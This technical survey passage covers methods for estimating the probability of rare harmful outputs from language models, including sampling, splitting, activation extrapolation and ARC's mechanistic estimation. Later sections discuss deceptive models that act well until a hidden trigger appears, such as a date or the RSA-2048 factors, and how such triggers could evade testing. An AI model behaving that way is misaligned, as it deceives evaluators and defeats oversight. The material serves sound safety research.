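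Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, train an approximation $\psi_\ell$, which they call a twist function. They use it in sequential Monte Carlo (SMC), a family of methods that extend a population of partial samples step by step and resample it along the way. When a proposal $g$ adds token $y_\ell$ to a response, the response's weight is multiplied by

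$$\frac{p(y_\ell \mid x, y_{<\ell})}{g(y_\ell \mid x, y_{<\ell})}\cdot\frac{\psi_\ell(y_{\le\ell})}{\psi_{\ell-1}(y_{<\ell})}.$$

Suppose $g$ is the reference model, and a token raises the estimated chance of harm from 0.001 to 0.01. The response's weight rises tenfold, so resampling makes about ten copies of it for every copy of a response whose estimated chance stayed the same. At the last token, the judge's verdict replaces the twist function. With $\psi_0 = 1$ and resampling at every step, the product of the average weights estimates $p$. A poor twist function makes this estimate noisier but does not bias it, as long as the function never assigns zero to a response that could still end in the event.

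The method was designed to sample from any target distribution that a reward defines, and rare events are a difficult case for it. Yang and colleagues note that training the twist function on a yes-or-no event requires examples of the event, and obtaining them can itself be a rare-event problem. *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem in constrained text generation, where the reward signal is too sparse to learn from if the base model rarely produces the target. Kim, Nam and colleagues repeatedly train the model on its own guided outputs, so that it moves towards the target in steps.

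Another remedy is to train twist functions in levels. A twist function for a mild version of the event is easier to learn, and the samples it produces can help train one for a stricter version. *Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models* (Zixuan Liu and three co-authors, August 2026) combines twisted SMC with the multilevel approach. A later paper from the same group, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026), classes the earlier method with those that must construct a proposal before they can estimate anything, and introduces a method that does not need one.

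### Weighted Ensemble sampling

Weighted Ensemble was first used in 1996 to simulate how proteins bind to each other. For a language model, it starts with $N$ empty responses, each with weight $1/N$, then repeats four steps at each of a series of checkpoints.

1. The reference model extends every partial response to the next checkpoint. The weights stay the same.
2. The algorithm sorts the partial responses into groups with, ideally, similar prospects of ending in the event. Let $W_b$ be the total weight of group $b$.
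3. It gives each group a number of places $n_b$, adding up to $N$. Liu and colleagues give every occupied group about the same number.
4. It fills each group's places by drawing members at random, with replacement and in proportion to their weights. Every response drawn gets weight $W_b/n_b$.

After the final checkpoint, the estimate is the total weight of the responses in the event.

If seven of eight equally weighted partial responses look harmless and one looks promising, resampling with four places per group replaces the promising one with four copies of weight 1/32 each. It keeps four harmless ones with weight 7/32 each, so the weights still sum to 1. The reference model then continues the four copies independently. Each copy that ends in the event adds 1/32 to the estimate, whereas a single hit among eight directly sampled responses would add 1/8. After many checkpoints, weights can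 be far below $1/N$, so a few thousand responses can be enough to detect an event with a probability of $10^{-5}$.

The estimate is unbiased for any grouping, even a meaningless one. The proof follows the quantity $\sum_i w_i\,\psi^*(y^{(i)})$, the total chance of harm that the weighted responses represent. Extending a response doesn't change its expected $\psi^*$, because $\psi^*$ is by definition an average over the model's continuations. Resampling doesn't change the expected total either. Each of a group's $n_b$ places has weight $W_b/n_b$ and goes to member $i$ with probability $w_i/W_b$, so the group's expected contribution is

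$$n_b\cdot\frac{W_b}{n_b}\sum_{i\in b}\frac{w_i}{W_b}\,\psi^*(y^{(i)}) = \sum_{i\in b} w_i\,\psi^*(y^{(i)}),$$

exactly what it was before. The total is $p$ at the start and the estimate at the end, so the estimate has mean $p$. The grouping may even adapt during the run, as long as it uses only what the run has already produced.

The variance does depend on the grouping. Liu and colleagues show that one round of resampling adds

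$$\sum_b \frac{W_b^2}{n_b}\,V_b,$$

where $V_b$ is the variance of $\psi^*$ within group $b$. Suppose that, of 100 equally weighted partial responses, one has a 1% chance of ending in the event and the others have none. If all of them share a single group, resampling loses the important one 37% of the time, and this step alone adds a relative error of about 100%. If the important one has its own group, resampling adds no error. The grouping doesn't have to predict the chance of harm accurately. It only has to keep responses with different chances apart.

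### Results for Weighted Ensemble

The main test used TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on simple children's stories, with a prompt about a girl who finds a large old cabinet. The event was a story that a toxicity classifier scored above a threshold. About a million direct samples included 13 such stories, a frequency of $1.24\times10^{-5}$. Each Weighted Ensemble run used 14,336 samples.

Liu and colleagues tried grouping unfinished stories by the classifier's score, but an early fragment is weak evidence of how a story will end. In other versions, they first grouped stories by clustering the model's internal activations, then switched to the score at the eighth checkpoint. In the table of results, efficiency is the number of direct samples equivalent to one Weighted Ensemble sample. The values for direct sampling are calculated from the event's frequency.

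| Grouping | Runs with an estimate of zero | Final stories in the event | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, averaged over tokens, then score | 2.9% | 76.7% | 2.16 |
| Layer 3 and last layer, latest token, then score | 5.9% | 53.8% | 2.02 |
| Layer 3, latest token, then score | 8.8% | 54.0% | 1.01 |
| Score throughout | 5.9% | 97.3% | 0.38 |
| Random | 91.2% | 0.1% | 0.18 |
| Direct sampling | 84% | 0.001% | 1 |

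The best groupings were about twice as efficient as direct sampling. Random grouping returned an estimate of zero in 91% of runs, not much more often than direct sampling with the same number of stories, which would do so in 84%. Grouping by score alone filled almost the whole final population with toxic stories but was less than half as efficient as direct sampling. Even with many toxic stories, the estimate can be poor if they all descend from a few ancestors that happened to survive.

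Even a twofold gain is uncertain, because it is calculated from the spread of a few dozen very uneven estimates and because Liu and colleagues selected these groupings from a larger set of layers and switching points. With the best grouping, the estimate from a single run has a standard deviation about 1.5 times its average. Reducing the error to 10% would take about 3.7 million stories, compared with 8 million for direct sampling. The idealized calculation for splitting gives about 22,000 at this probability, so the groupings achieve very little of the possible gain. The paper also reports relative errors as low as 1%, but a reference value based on 13 stories has a standard error of about 28%.

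Two methods that construct proposals did worse in the same test. The spread of their estimates implies an efficiency of about 0.5 for twisted SMC and 0.6 for the steered proposals of Angell and colleagues. Their developers might have tuned them better, and Angell and colleagues reported gains of 10 to 20 times in their own experiments.

Another test put harmful requests from StrongREJECT to Llama-3.1-8B in five runs of 1,024 samples each. In 10,000 direct samples, a request about illegal goods drew a harmful answer 0.25% of the time. Twisted SMC found no harmful answers to this request, although direct sampling would average two or three per run. The average estimate from Weighted Ensemble with internal activations was 26% away from the reference value, and its estimates had less than half the spread expected of direct sampling. But its spread was no smaller than that of direct sampling for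 requests about disinformation and hate, which succeeded 2.6% and 3.8% of the time, often enough not to need a special method.

Weighted Ensemble samples can be reused when the definition of harm changes. The responses all come from the reference model, and their weights don't depend on the event, so they give an unbiased estimate for any other event. A proposal built for the old definition, by contrast, may almost never produce the newly included outputs. Liu and colleagues tested this on another story prompt by lowering the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the event's frequency from $4.4\times10^{-5}$ to $2.9\times10^{-4}$. Reused samples from Weighted Ensemble with internal activations gave estimates between $2.8\times10^{-4}$ and $3.0\times10^{-4}$. Those from twisted SMC and the steered proposals gave about $1.1\times10^{-4}$ and $1.2\times10^{-4}$, an underestimate of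 roughly 60%. Lowering the threshold on the same score is a mild change, though. For a different kind of harm, the estimate would stay unbiased, but the grouping might be no better than random.

### A random walk through finished responses

Dorman and colleagues change finished responses instead of copying unfinished ones. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, they give each response a numerical score $\phi(y)$ and sample from tilted versions of the reference model's distribution,

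$$p_\lambda(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y\mid x)\,e^{-\lambda\phi(y)}}{Z(\lambda)}.$$

This distribution has the same form as the MHIS proposal, but over outputs instead of inputs, and a negative $\lambda$ favors high scores. Samples are drawn from it with transition path sampling, a method from computational chemistry that is a version of the Metropolis–Hastings walk. Each step cuts the current response at a random point and samples a new ending from the reference model. For responses of fixed length, the walk accepts the result with probability $\min(1, e^{-\lambda(\phi_{\text{new}}-\phi_{\text{old}})})$.

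Dorman's conference slides give an example with the prompt "The sky is" and a readability index that is higher for text that is harder to read. The walk starts from "blue and cloudy. What day is it?", which has an index of −3.86. The new ending "blue, radiant and dazzling" raises the index to 2.26, so the walk accepts it. The next suggestion replaces "dazzling" with "cloudy" and lowers the index to 0.91. The walk had a 0.87 probability of accepting this change, but in the example it rejects it.

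The experiments ran such walks at ten strengths of tilt in each direction, with several walks in parallel. An estimator called MBAR then combined the samples. It solves for all the constants $Z(\lambda_k)$ together and gives each response the importance weight

$$w(y) = \left[\sum_k \alpha_k\,\frac{e^{-\lambda_k\phi(y)}}{Z(\lambda_k)}\right]^{-1},$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the share of samples from tilt $k$. The reference model's probabilities cancel out of this weight, so the method needs only completions, not access to the model's internals.

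The reference model, TinyStories-8M, generated 100 tokens from a fixed prompt. The scores were the readability index and the log-probability of the completion. With about 400 million generated tokens for each score, direct sampling produced few or no stories in the tails, whereas the tilted walks covered them. Many of the stories with the highest readability index were highly repetitive rather than sophisticated, such as one that repeats the syllable "ru" dozens of times, and the model gave them a fairly high probability. No human author would write this, which supports Cohen and colleagues' warning against inferring $p$ from human behavior.

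### A gain of $10^8$ and no hits below $10^{-5}$

According to the slides, the method estimated probabilities as low as $10^{-14}$ from about $10^6$ samples, a $10^8$-fold improvement over direct sampling. This factor compares the number of samples used with the $10^{14}$ that direct sampling would need to expect one hit. It does not measure a reduction in error. The comparison run of about four million direct samples can check the distribution only down to about $10^{-6}$, and Yang and colleagues note that the deep tails remain unverified. In the paper's own checks, doubling the length of the walks changed some tail estimates by almost their full value, so Dorman and colleagues conclude only that the estimates are likely of the right order of magnitude, a more cautious claim than the one in the slides.

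Yang and colleagues also ran the method on events whose probabilities they had verified independently. It gave estimates for moderately frequent events but got no hits on events with probabilities below about $10^{-5}$. They attribute this to the walk's local edits, which make isolated groups of outputs hard to reach.

Both results can be right because their targets differ. Almost every new ending changes the readability index a little, and the walk can keep the improvements and build on them, as multilevel splitting does, with the tilt in place of levels. If each of fourteen successive improvements has a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a new ending, the walk finds them all in about 140 attempts, though the chance of getting all fourteen at once is $10^{-14}$.

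An isolated event has no such intermediate steps. If the score is 1 for outputs in the event and 0 for all others, the tilt has no effect until the first hit, and every new ending is another draw from the reference model. On average, each new ending has a chance close to $p$ of landing in the event, so the first hit takes about $1/p$ attempts, as in direct sampling. If $p = 10^{-7}$, a walk of 400,000 steps would have about a 4% chance of finding the event.

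A graded score is necessary here but may not be enough. Yang and colleagues report that score-guided walks can fail even where Iterative Unalignment, their method of training a proposal, succeeds with an informative signal. This is plausibly because the walk has to find each better text by chance, and it can get stuck on a high-scoring response that no single new ending improves. Gradient training instead changes the model's token probabilities in many contexts at once.

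Dorman and colleagues write that a property absent from nearly all outputs requires a smoothly varying proxy that correlates well with it. For judged harm, finding such a proxy is the same unsolved problem as finding a surrogate for training a proposal. Without the proxy, a tilted walk with no hits is less informative than direct sampling with no hits. The upper limit of $3/n$ does not apply to the walk, because its successive responses are neither independent nor drawn from the reference model's distribution.

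## Extrapolating from activations and logits

Importance sampling and splitting have to generate samples in which the event occurs, or at least need a score that rises as samples get closer to it. Extrapolation needs no examples of the event. It runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values, and computes how much of that distribution lies in the region where the model would produce the event. The estimate can be positive even if none of the inputs comes close to that region, but its accuracy depends on whether the fitted distribution is correct where there are no data.

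Wu and Hilton tested two methods of this kind on the same transformers as their input searches. Both the methods and the searches estimated the probability that a chosen token has the highest logit on a random input.

### A Gaussian for the logit gap

The simpler method, Gaussian Logit Difference, records how far the target token's logit falls short of the highest logit on each input:

$$\Delta_t(x) = M_t(x) - \max_i M_i(x).$$

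The model outputs the target token when the gap between the target's logit and the largest logit is zero. If the target's logit minus the largest logit has mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in the samples, fitting a Gaussian gives the estimate $\Pr[\mathcal{N}(m,\sigma^2)\ge 0]$. For example, if the target's logit is on average 12 below the largest, with a standard deviation of 2, zero is six standard deviations above the mean and the estimate is about $10^{-9}$.

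Small errors in the fit greatly change the estimate this far into the tail. With a standard deviation of 2.2 instead of 2, the estimate would be 25 times higher. The shape of the distribution is a bigger worry, because samples near the mean provide almost no information about how quickly the probability falls six standard deviations away. Hilton reports that a Gaussian fit the tails of the logits poorly. In the published comparison, the method did barely better than guessing the same number for every token, even though four constants in its formula were fitted to the true probabilities.

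### Quadratic Logit Decomposition

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) splits each activation vector into two parts and treats them as independent, so it can combine the first part from one input with the second part from another. It doesn't assume a shape for the tail.

1. Run the model on $n$ random inputs and record the activation vector $v$ just before the final matrix that turns activations into logits.
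2. Whiten the vectors. Compute their mean $m$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, choose a matrix $A$ with $AA^\top=\Sigma$, and set $u = A^{-1}(v-m)$. The coordinates of $u$ have mean zero and variance one, and are uncorrelated with each other.
3. Choose a direction $d$ and split each whitened vector into a part $a$ along $d$ and a remainder $b$, so that $u = a + b$.
4. Combine every $a$ with every $b$, and report the fraction of combinations that would make the model output the target token:

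$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\Big|\big\{(i,j) : a^{(i)} + b^{(j)} \in S\big\}\Big|.$$

Here $S$ is the set of whitened activations for which the target has the highest logit. With 65,536 inputs there are about 4.3 billion combinations of $a$ and $b$, as many as the inputs in the brute-force run that supplied the reference values. Because $S$ is convex, the values of $a$ that give a point in $S$ for a given $b$ form a single interval, so QLD can sort the $a$'s and look up how many lie in that interval instead of checking each combination. Almost all the compute goes to running the model, and the same runs can be reused for every target token.

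The choice of direction matters because $a$ has one dimension and $b$ has 511, so for most directions $b$ would almost entirely determine the output. Wu and Hilton use the direction of the shortest vector in $S$. If whitened activations were Gaussian, this vector would be the most probable activation that produces the target.

The paper explains the benefit of an even split with a simple case in which $a$ and $b$ are independent Gaussian numbers. The table gives the approximate number of samples QLD needs to consistently get a positive estimate.

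| The event occurs when | Samples needed | If $p = 10^{-9}$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ is large enough | $p^{-1}$ | 1,000,000,000 |
| $a + 2b$ is large enough | $p^{-5/9}$ | 100,000 |
| $a + b$ is large enough | $p^{-1/2}$ | 32,000 |

In the last row, the event usually occurs because both parts are fairly large, and each is that large with probability roughly $\sqrt{p}$. Direct sampling needs a single input on which both are large, whereas QLD needs only one input with a large $a$ and another with a large $b$. In the first row, recombination doesn't help because it never produces a value of $a$ that wasn't already in the samples.

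### The cost of assuming independence

Whitening removes correlation, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are each far from zero on one input in a thousand, equally often in the positive and the negative direction, and the event requires both to be large and positive. QLD would estimate its probability as $1/2000 \times 1/2000$, or $2.5\times10^{-7}$. If $a$ and $b$ are always far from zero on the same inputs, with independent signs, they are uncorrelated, but the true probability is $2.5\times10^{-4}$, a thousand times higher. If they are never far from zero on the same input, they are also uncorrelated, but the true probability is zero.

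The next table gives the average losses from Wu and Hilton's comparison, calculated with the same calibration curves and Itakura–Saito loss as for the input searches.

| Model | Best constant | Gaussian Logit Difference | QLD | Better of the two input searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 2.49 | 2.36 | 1.70 | 1.37 |
| 2 layers | 2.59 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 1.65 |
| 4 layers | 2.62 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 1.48 |

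QLD clearly extracts some information, but less on the larger models. On the 4-layer model, its typical error was a factor of about 9, compared with 14 for the constant and 5 for the better input search. These are averages, and the improvement varies a lot by type of input. QLD reduced the 4-layer loss from 2.70 to 1.57 for random English words, but only from 2.48 to 2.43 for hexadecimal strings.

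When Wu and Hilton ran QLD with many more samples, its performance improved but levelled off before matching the input searches. Enough samples would remove the error from an uneven split, so they attribute the remaining error to the independence assumption. Parulekar and Liu found that some of the original error came from a bug in the public code for choosing the direction. Fixing the bug improved QLD's results.

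### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu also replaced the recombination step. Their method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), fits an explicit distribution to the whitened activations and then applies multilevel splitting to activations instead of text. The score is the target's logit minus the highest other logit, which rises gradually and takes little compute to calculate from an activation. Each level keeps the top 40% of 2,000 activations, so an event with probability $10^{-9}$ takes about 23 levels. Between levels, copies of the kept activations take 900 steps of a random walk that drifts towards activations that are more probable under the fitted distribution.

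In the fitted distribution, each whitened coordinate independently follows a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which is shaped like a Gaussian in the middle but has much heavier tails. A value above six occurs about once in a thousand draws, compared with once in a billion for a standard Gaussian. Tail thickness makes a large difference on difficult inputs. Parulekar and Liu tried several thicknesses on twelve target tokens for hexadecimal strings. The estimate was at least a thousand times too low for 92% of tokens with a Gaussian, 50% with ten degrees of freedom, 8% with five and none with three. Tail thickness hardly mattered for two other input distributions.

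GA-AMLS therefore still assumes independence. By default, it treats all 512 coordinates of the activation as independent and assumes the shape of each one's distribution, whereas QLD treats two parts of the activation as independent and takes the distribution of each from the data. Parulekar and Liu acknowledge this, but they see an advantage in having an assumption that is explicit and easy to replace. When they used a distribution in which the coordinates tend to be extreme together, the one remaining severe failure on hexadecimal strings disappeared.

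Splitting computes the event's probability under the fitted distribution, so any mismatch between the fitted and true tails carries over into the estimate. Some of the extreme activations may also not correspond to any possible text. A slow random walk seems to be a smaller problem, since successive scores became nearly unrelated within tens of steps. Repeated runs for the same token usually agreed to within a factor of about 1.3, but the standard deviation of errors across tokens ranged from a factor of 5 in the best setting to more than 1,000 in the worst. Agreement between runs is therefore not evidence that an estimate is accurate. The method is also slow, taking nearly seven minutes per token on the 2-layer model, compared with about a second for QLD.

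### Why the ranking depends on the penalty for underestimates

Which activation method is better depends on the relative cost of estimates that are too high and too low. Parulekar and Liu make this choice explicit with the Shifted-Power Bregman loss. For a true probability $\mu$ and an estimate $\hat\mu$, it is

$$\mu^{\alpha-2}\int_{\mu}^{\hat\mu} (t-\mu)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt.$$

The small shift $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, so estimates can be scored without first calibrating them against true probabilities. The factor in front keeps the loss for a given relative error about the same at every level of rarity. The exponent $\alpha$ controls how the loss treats underestimates relative to overestimates. At $\alpha = 1.5$, an estimate ten times too low gets the same loss as one ten times too high, and larger values penalize underestimates more. With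 $\alpha = 2$ and no shift, the formula gives the Itakura–Saito loss.

| Error in the estimate | Loss at $\alpha = 1.5$ | Loss at $\alpha = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 times too high | 59 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 times too low | 59 | 992 |

These values ignore the shift, which slightly lowers them. At $\alpha = 2$, a few severe underestimates can outweigh many overestimates, which reverses the ranking of the two methods.

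| Model | QLD, $\alpha = 1.5$ | GA-AMLS, $\alpha = 1.5$ | QLD, $\alpha = 2$ | GA-AMLS, $\alpha = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 67 | 17 | 7.9 | 670 |
| 2 layers | 54 | 51 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers | 47 | 28 | 857 | 4,547 |

QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. GA-AMLS's estimates are closer to the truth on average but more scattered, and some are far too low. With a symmetric penalty, GA-AMLS beats QLD except on the 2-layer model, where the two perform about equally well. Part of this lead depends on the tokens with the noisiest reference values. After Parulekar and Liu removed tokens that appeared fewer than 20 times in the brute-force run, GA-AMLS's lead at $\alpha = 1.5$ no longer held on every model.

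Both methods are still inaccurate. An average loss of 28 at $\alpha = 1.5$ corresponds to every estimate being wrong by a factor of about 250. Most estimates are better than that, because the worst ones dominate the average.

QLD tends to overestimate the event's probability, which is safe for a KL bound, but it sometimes underestimates it, which is unsafe. At $\alpha = 2$, the loss from an overestimate on these tokens is at most about 20, since no estimate is above 1 and no true probability is below $10^{-9}$. The average losses of 857 and 2,017 must therefore come from severe underestimates. On the 2-layer model, nearly all of the loss comes from hexadecimal strings.

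### The case for estimating without examples

ARC, where QLD originated, still pursues this approach even though input search performed better in the first comparison. ARC begins its argument with cases like the SHA-256 model, where no search can succeed. The probability is still easy to estimate in such cases because nothing in the hash function's structure makes one output more likely than another.

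In practice, the goal is to catch a model that behaves well until it detects a cue, such as Hilton's example of a model that misbehaves once it detects that the year is 2032. Testers may be unable to write fake news articles realistic enough to trigger the misbehavior. Hilton suggests that they could randomize the details they can't guess, such as the name of the president, so that at least a tiny fraction of the articles would trigger it. Suppose three neurons each detect a different detail, and the model misbehaves only if all three are active. If each neuron were active on one article in a thousand, independently of the others, an estimator that found this structure could multiply the three probabilities to get $10^{-9}$, without needing an article that activates all three.

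The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) adds that such an estimate could be useful even if rough. A model that is only pretending to be harmless will sometimes mistake a test for a real opportunity, whereas a harmless model would almost never carry out a complicated catastrophic action by accident. The two probabilities should be so far apart that even a crude method could distinguish them. Distinguishing them is easier than supplying the probability for a KL bound.

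### When multiplying probabilities fails

Multiplying the probabilities of conditions with no known connection applies what ARC calls the presumption of independence. Mathematicians also reason this way, and Gabriel Wu, Hilton's co-author, gives an example in his thesis. If one treats the primality of $x$ and of $x+2$ as independent events, the density of the primes implies that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. Most mathematicians believe this, but nobody had proved it when Wu wrote his thesis.

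The same presumption can fail badly. *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025) estimates the number of valid Sudoku grids by treating the 27 constraints on rows, columns and boxes as independent. This gives $3\times10^{-5}$ grids, but the true number is about $7\times10^{21}$. Counting exactly the ways to fill the nine boxes, and treating only the rows and columns as independent, raises the estimate to about 15,000, which is still more than 17 orders of magnitude too low.

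This mistake can arise in many ways in neural networks. One approach is to approximate the distribution of activations at each layer, for example by a Gaussian, and use it to compute the distribution at the next. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives a simple case in which this fails. The first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function $h(x)$ and passes it on together with $x$. The second layer computes $h(x)$ again and checks whether the two answers match. They always match, but a method that models one layer at a time misses that both answers come from the same calculation. It treats them as independent fair coin flips and estimates a 50% chance of a match.

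Properties of the inputs can also be correlated in ways the model does not represent. A LessWrong post by a former ARC researcher imagines an AI that behaves catastrophically if a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. Suppose each property appears twice in 10,000 prompts. If the properties are independent, the probability of all three is $8\times10^{-12}$. If they always appear together, it is one in 5,000. It may be impossible to tell from the model's internals which figure is closer to the truth.

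A general method that is always accurate is almost certainly infeasible, because accurately estimating the average output of an arbitrary efficient program is at least NP-hard. ARC concedes this and instead aims for estimates that account for whatever information the training process used to build the model.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC has since turned this aim into a conjecture, which Hilton presents in his talk and *Competing with sampling* (ARC, 2025) states in more detail. The conjecture is roughly that an algorithm that reasons from a network's structure should be able to match or beat random sampling at any estimate, given a suitable explanation of that structure. The explanation is a string of data that the algorithm reads. It can be about as long as the list of the network's parameters, and no human has to understand it.

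Write $M_\theta(c,x)$ for the output of a network with parameters $\theta$, where $x$ is random and $c$ is a context that selects the question. The principle asserts that for every $\theta$ there is an explanation $\pi$ with which an estimator $G$ achieves

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big]$$

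in about the time it takes to run the network $1/\varepsilon^2$ times. This is the error that $1/\varepsilon^2$ random samples would give. The context is there to prevent a trick. If there were only one question, the explanation could simply contain the answer.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC hasn't formally defined. Sampling extrapolates a pattern from the observed cases to the others. A mechanistic estimator may do this only if there is a reason to expect the pattern to continue. For example, if a network outputs 1 on a hundred inputs and nothing in its known structure explains why, the estimator may count those hundred outputs but may not infer that other inputs also produce 1.

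An estimator that only matched sampling would not be enough for rare events, because if an event has a probability below $1/n$, an estimate of zero already meets the error limit for $n$ samples. The hope is that an estimator that never does worse than sampling would do far better on highly structured networks, such as trained ones. In ARC's example, a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. An estimator that used this structure could estimate the product of $10^{-18}$ from about three million samples instead of $10^{18}$. The estimate would be crude, because three million samples would give only a handful of hits in total. Reducing the error to 10% would take about 300 million samples, still far fewer than $10^{18}$.

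The principle also guarantees only that an explanation exists. Hilton's main caveat is backdoors, which are hidden triggers that someone has built into a network. There may be no efficient way to tell whether a network contains a backdoor, so the estimator might need someone to point it out. ARC therefore also proposes a stronger version of the principle, in which a second algorithm follows training and builds the explanation as the network develops. This algorithm would use about as much compute as training does, at best doubling the compute needed to produce a model.

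### Results for random networks

So far, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has beaten sampling on networks and other mathematical objects whose parameters are random. By the end of 2025, it had an algorithm for estimating the fraction of space that satisfies many random linear inequalities at once. One version of this problem is finding the probability that every output of a one-layer random network is positive. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers a wider class of problems. Its methods alternate between doing a step of the calculation exactly and making a simplification that keeps the calculation manageable.

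The most substantial result is for multilayer perceptrons, which are networks of fully connected layers. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for estimating the average output of a particular random network over Gaussian inputs without running the network on any input. The method describes the activations at each layer by their cumulants. The first two orders of cumulants are the means and covariances, and higher orders measure departures from a Gaussian distribution. The effect of a matrix multiplication on the cumulants is easy to calculate exactly. The method approximates the nonlinear function that follows by expanding it in a series of polynomials and keeping a limited number of terms. Tracking higher orders of cumulants makes the estimate more accurate but takes more time.

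For networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, the best version of the method provably needs less computation than sampling, by a factor proportional to the network's width, if the required error is small enough. In tests on networks with four hidden layers and 256 neurons per layer, the method outperformed sampling across seven orders of magnitude of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew as the events became rarer. The estimates are also differentiable, so in principle a developer could train a network to lower the estimated probability directly, without first finding a failure to train on.

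Random weights make the problem much easier because they contain no learned structure. Hilton expects trained models to be much harder because the estimator has to find and use the structure that training adds. The method's compute and error also depend more heavily on depth than those of sampling do, so the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes the result as an early step. The center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists what the program needs, including two large items: tools that identify structure as training adds it, and a way to handle real-world inputs, such as the prompts that ChatGPT receives.

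### Can a hidden trigger defeat the approach?

The former ARC researcher doubts that estimates of this kind will ever be good enough. The post's main example is the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random words as a prompt, writes at least a hundred words and ends with "I want to kill you". A story could reach that ending in so many unlikely ways that the researcher sees no prospect of adding up their probabilities. The post lists ARC's results at the time as QLD, which lost to importance sampling, and one theorem about a toy problem. The later work on random networks is stronger evidence that estimation without samples can work at all, but it doesn't address this example.

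That question is much closer to what a KL argument requires than the probability of a single token is. Random decoding is not an obstacle in principle because, as Hilton points out, one can treat the random numbers that select each token as part of the input. But a hundred-word answer takes more than a hundred runs of the model, and each run depends on the tokens chosen before it. Any approximation error could therefore accumulate over many more steps than in a four-layer network.

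The post also reports ARC's usual reply, that an estimate need only be as good as what the model itself "knows" about the probability. A model waiting for a signal must have some expectation that the signal will come, and an estimator that uses the same information should detect the danger. The researcher spent a year at ARC without finding a clear meaning for "knows" here. If it means the probability that the model uses in its own planning, the task is to read a belief out of the model, a separate unsolved problem that ARC calls eliciting latent knowledge. If it means something broader, the standard is too vague to test. The reply also helps little with accidental failures, because a model usually has no information about how often odd prompts will make it misbehave.

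A hidden trigger poses a different difficulty. In an example the post credits to Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, an AI behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a particular 617-digit number. The factors are easy to check but extremely hard to find, and the AI can expect that someone will eventually publish them. If testers fill the relevant part of the prompt with random 1,024-bit numbers, the chance of hitting a factor is about $10^{-308}$. A perfect estimator would report this probability, and training to reduce such a small number would have no effect. The estimate would be correct for the testers' prompts but no help in predicting how the AI will behave once the factors appear in the news.

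ARC had already conceded this kind of case in a footnote about an AI that picks a cryptographic puzzle it expects someone to solve. ARC proposes that the estimator understand future inputs as well as the AI does, which again depends on extracting the AI's knowledge. Hilton mentions the possibility of defining the input distribution by a property instead of by a procedure for generating examples. An estimator that could handle such a definition could assess how the model behaves on prompts that contain the correct factors of RSA-2048 without anyone having to find them. The testers would still have to suspect that those factors were the trigger, and an AI could choose from an unlimited number of similar puzzles.

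## Forecasting rare failures from more frequent ones

Quadratic Logit Decomposition and its relatives extrapolate from a model's internal values. Researchers have also extrapolated from failure rates, by fitting a curve where failures are common enough to measure and extending it to where they are rare. They have done this across queries, from a small evaluation set to a large deployment, and across models, from one that often fails to one that rarely does.

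### From hundreds of queries to tens of thousands

Jones and colleagues start with $m$ evaluation queries and, for each, the probability $p$ that a sampled output shows the behavior. From these they predict the highest $p$ among a much larger number $n$ of new queries from the same distribution. This maximum matters to the KL argument because the upper bound on a policy's harm rate for a prompt rises with $p$ for that prompt.

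They first convert each probability to a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p).$$

A probability of $10^{-9}$ has a score of −3.03, $10^{-3}$ has −1.93 and 0.5 has 0.37. The transformation spreads out probabilities near 0 and near 1, and no score can correspond to a probability above 1. They then assume that the chance of a query exceeding a high score $s$ falls exponentially with $s$:

$$\ln \Pr(\psi > s) \approx a s + b, \qquad a < 0.$$

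Ordinary least squares on the ten highest evaluation scores gives $a$ and $b$. If $Q(n)$ is the probability that one query in $n$ exceeds, setting the left side to $\ln(1/n)$ and solving gives a power law,

$$-\ln Q(n) = e^{b/a}\,n^{1/a}.$$

The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random draws. Its central theorem is that, under fairly general conditions, the suitably rescaled maximum approaches one of three families of distributions. One of these, the Gumbel family, has an upper tail of this exponential form. Jones and colleagues expect this form here by analogy with the scaling laws of pretraining, in which the logarithm of a model's loss falls steadily with the logarithm of compute. They suggest that searching more queries for the worst one is a little like optimizing for longer. This analogy is a heuristic, and convergence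 to a Gumbel distribution does not guarantee a straight line at practical sample sizes. For example, the maximum of Gaussian draws also approaches a Gumbel distribution, but a Gaussian's tail keeps bending downwards, so a fitted line would overshoot.

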